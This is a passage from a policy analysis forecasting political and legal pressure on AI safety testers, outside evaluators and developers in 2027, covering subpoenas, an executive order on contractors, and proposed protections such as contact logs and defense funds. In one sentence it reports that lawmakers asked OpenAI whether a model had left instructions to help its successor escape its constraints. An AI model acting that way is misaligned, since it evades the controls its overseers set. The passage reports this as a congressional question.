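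The counterargument is that a government can want the tests without wanting the testers to be independent. The Commerce Department's testing center, renamed again as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, had no permanent leader by November and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report that the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, and that a White House official mentioned coordination problems.

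Closer control could speed up decisions and keep dangerous details secret, but it also makes abuse harder to detect. If the White House delayed a model that had produced criticism of the president, outsiders could not easily tell whether the reason was concern about hacking or the criticism. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about the testing framework.

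House Republicans complained in 2024 that developers had let the Biden administration inspect new models before release. Trump's officials have built a stronger version of that arrangement, and Democrats could now make the same complaint. Federal support protects testing from being called a plot against the administration, but it also lets critics say that testing serves the administration.

### Subpoenas after January 3, 2027

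Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the November 2026 midterms and take control on January 3. Jim Jordan will then lose the power to issue subpoenas, and Jamie Raskin, a Democrat, is in line to replace him as committee chairman. A House subpoena asking METR about its donors is therefore unlikely before 2029, unless Jordan sends one in his last weeks in the post.

Subpoenas to developers, however, have become more likely. In August, 29 House Democrats led by Greg Casar and a colleague signed a letter to OpenAI about its security incidents. Stanciuc counts 23 questions across that letter and another sent the same day, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. Casar's group also wanted the chief executives of the largest AI companies to testify under oath, but members of the minority cannot compel anyone to appear. From January, a Democratic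 committee chair can issue the same request as a subpoena. Robert Garcia, who responded to the election by saying "Lawyer up," is in line to lead the House Oversight Committee.

AI safety will have to compete for the committees' time. NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list of Trump investigations* (2026) mentions the Epstein files, Musk, the Iran war and the president's business interests. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) lists planned technology inquiries, and in late November its newest entries were about the chipmaker Nvidia and the return of its chief executive, Jensen Huang. Several Republicans wanted answers about Huang too, so not every AI inquiry will divide the parties.

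Outside experts are not safe under Democratic control either. On November 12 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, told more than 30 companies, individuals and agencies in writing to preserve records. House Science Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Lofgren Notifies Agencies, Companies, and Individuals Tied to Committee Oversight* (2026) lists Judith Curry and John Christy, two climate scientists known for disputing mainstream views of global warming, among the recipients. A preservation letter is much milder than a subpoena, but this one shows that Democrats will also name individual researchers in an investigation.

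Democratic subpoenas could also lead to the release of internal documents, which AI companies have avoided so far. Committees control the records they receive, and Morrison Foerster advises companies to assume that anything they give Congress will become public. Suppose a committee obtained OpenAI's internal messages about the Hugging Face attack to prove negligence. The messages would probably include safety researchers' doubts, jokes and remarks about politicians. Democrats might publish the passages that embarrass OpenAI's executives, and a conservative journalist could then use the same pages to tell a different story.

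On November 20, Trump signed Executive Order 14438 to restrict what federal contractors can hand over to Congress. It requires them to alert the White House to congressional requests about their work for, or communications with, the executive branch, and to withhold material the administration considers confidential. Agencies must consider cancelling the contracts of companies that disobey, or barring them from new ones, according to Inquisitr's *Trump orders contractors to notify White House before responding to Congress* (2026). *Trump exec order pushes White House as gatekeeper between contractors and Congress* (Wakeman, 2026) describes the new role this gives the president's staff.

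An AI developer with government business could lose its contracts if it answers Congress fully, or face contempt proceedings if it holds back. Tillipman (2026) makes this objection for contractors generally in *Trump’s new contractor executive order is an affront to Congress’ oversight authority*. The executive order should matter less if a committee asks only about a company's own safety tests, but the company may have shared those tests with the government under the June framework. A nonprofit evaluator without federal contracts could probably answer more freely.

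Republicans will still run the federal agencies, and private groups can still sue. State officials from both parties may join in, because Democrats won the attorney general's office in Texas, Georgia, Iowa and Kansas. Morrison Foerster expects those offices and plaintiffs' lawyers to use committee reports to guide their own cases. Critics of Stanford's researchers used documents in much the same way, moving from the Twitter Files to hearings and then to court.

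### What different teams can expect in 2027

Staff who work on elections, misinformation and political bias will probably face the most partisan pressure, because the accusations once made against social media trust and safety teams apply to them with the least change. Federal officials, through purchasing rules, and Republican state officials will press companies to avoid answers they consider left-wing. Democrats are likely to ask whether companies have softened answers to please Trump. Morrison Foerster's *Congressional Investigations Quarterly* (2026) already identifies government influence over private decisions about speech as a likely subject for 2027. Developers will probably keep publishing bias tests, which they can show to federal buyers, and put less effort into correcting election falsehoods. This forecast will be wrong if, by the end of 2027, no congressional committee, federal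 agency or state attorney general has opened a formal inquiry into the political slant of a chatbot's answers.

Usage policy teams will face the most pressure from their largest customers. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed what can happen to a company that refuses one. Democrats will press from the other side. According to the same Morrison Foerster review, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked technology companies in July about their military AI contracts and their protections against domestic surveillance and autonomous killing. Companies will probably respond by writing exceptions for government users rather than firing the people who write the rules. This prediction will be wrong if, by the end of 2027, the Pentagon signs a new contract that lets a developer forbid a lawful military use.

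Catastrophic-risk testing will probably survive, because officials want to know whether a model can break into a network, both parties' voters are worried, and a serious accident would be expensive for the company. Developers are more likely to face pressure to test faster, publish less and show the results to the White House first. Commercial competition also encourages speed and secrecy, so it will be difficult to separate its effects from those of political pressure. This prediction would be wrong if a federal agency or congressional committee formally accused a company's biological or cyber testers of suppressing lawful speech, or if one of the accord's six signatories publicly abandoned that testing before the end of 2027.

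Outside evaluators are in the weakest position because they need both a donor's money and a developer's permission. Republican committees can't subpoena them after January, so attacks will probably concentrate on their funding, friendships and foreign staff. The accord requires an external auditor, but the published commitments don't require the auditor to be a nonprofit or to have employee-like access. A cautious company could satisfy them by hiring a consulting firm that wants other work from the company. The companies' choices by December 31 will give an early indication. If nonprofits that rely on donations have employee-like access at three or more of the six signatories by the end of 2027, this forecast is wrong.

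### Protections worth having

None of the commonly proposed protections would have stopped Musk from cutting X's election team or Zuckerberg from ending fact-checking, because an owner can usually close a team. The protections are more useful against outsiders, and some would also make it harder for a company to hide information.

Public rules help because users can compare a decision with what the company promised. Twitter's secret limits on accounts did more damage to its reputation than many of its announced bans. A former trust and safety director argues in Tech Policy Press that companies have essentially one chance to build public trust in a new technology, and that hiding failures ensures that a leak will reveal them. Her example is Meta's leaked policy on romantic chatbot conversations with minors. Disclosure can also give critics material, as when they took the figure of 22 million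 tweets from the Election Integrity Partnership's own report. A developer can't publish every detail of a test for biological weapons, but it should explain what a number counts beside the number and report when executives override a rule.

Logs of government contact would probably do the most good. An entry could give the date, the official's office, the request, the rule the company applied and its decision. Twitter could have used such a log to show how often it rejected the FBI's reports, and the plaintiffs in *Murthy v. Missouri* could have used one to look for the link they failed to prove between officials' requests and the platforms' decisions. Yoel Roth and Michael Shellenberger, who agreed on little else, both wanted officials' contacts with platforms disclosed. Logs miss phone calls unless someone writes them down, and some conversations about cyberattacks must stay secret for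 a while. Executive Order 14438 may also complicate sharing a log with Congress. A company that published summaries every quarter would at least have a record from before any investigation began.

A legal defense fund would address the imbalance in *Hines v. Stamos*, where suing cost much less than being sued. METR is far smaller than Stanford, and a $3 million defense would consume nearly a third of the $10 million it received through RAND's program. Donors would need to commit the money in advance, because they may back out after a subpoena, and the fund should cover individual employees as well as their organization. The fund would not stop threats or restore a lost grant. If Anthropic's investors paid for it, critics would also include it in their diagrams of funding ties.

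Varied funding protects an evaluator from the loss of any one donor, and it probably helped the University of Washington's researchers outlast Stanford's. For METR, money from donors with no stake in Anthropic would also weaken the best argument against its independence. Government grants can disappear after an election, and direct payment by developers creates a conflict of interest. Several developers could pay into a common fund whose managers assign the evaluators, so that no company chooses or directly pays its own. Developers would have to give up some control, which may be why current agreements are so different.

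A politically mixed staff is harder to arrange. Twitter's employees gave almost all their political donations to Democrats, and a few more conservatives might have noticed how blocking the Hunter Biden laptop story would look. But a quota would be a poor way to hire them, since California restricts employers' control over workers' political affiliations, and a token conservative could always be outvoted. Developers could instead recruit from places that safety teams often overlook, such as the military and state government, and ask reviewers from both parties to examine the rules for how models answer political questions. Mixed staffing matters less for testing whether a model can hack a network, because anyone can check the result.
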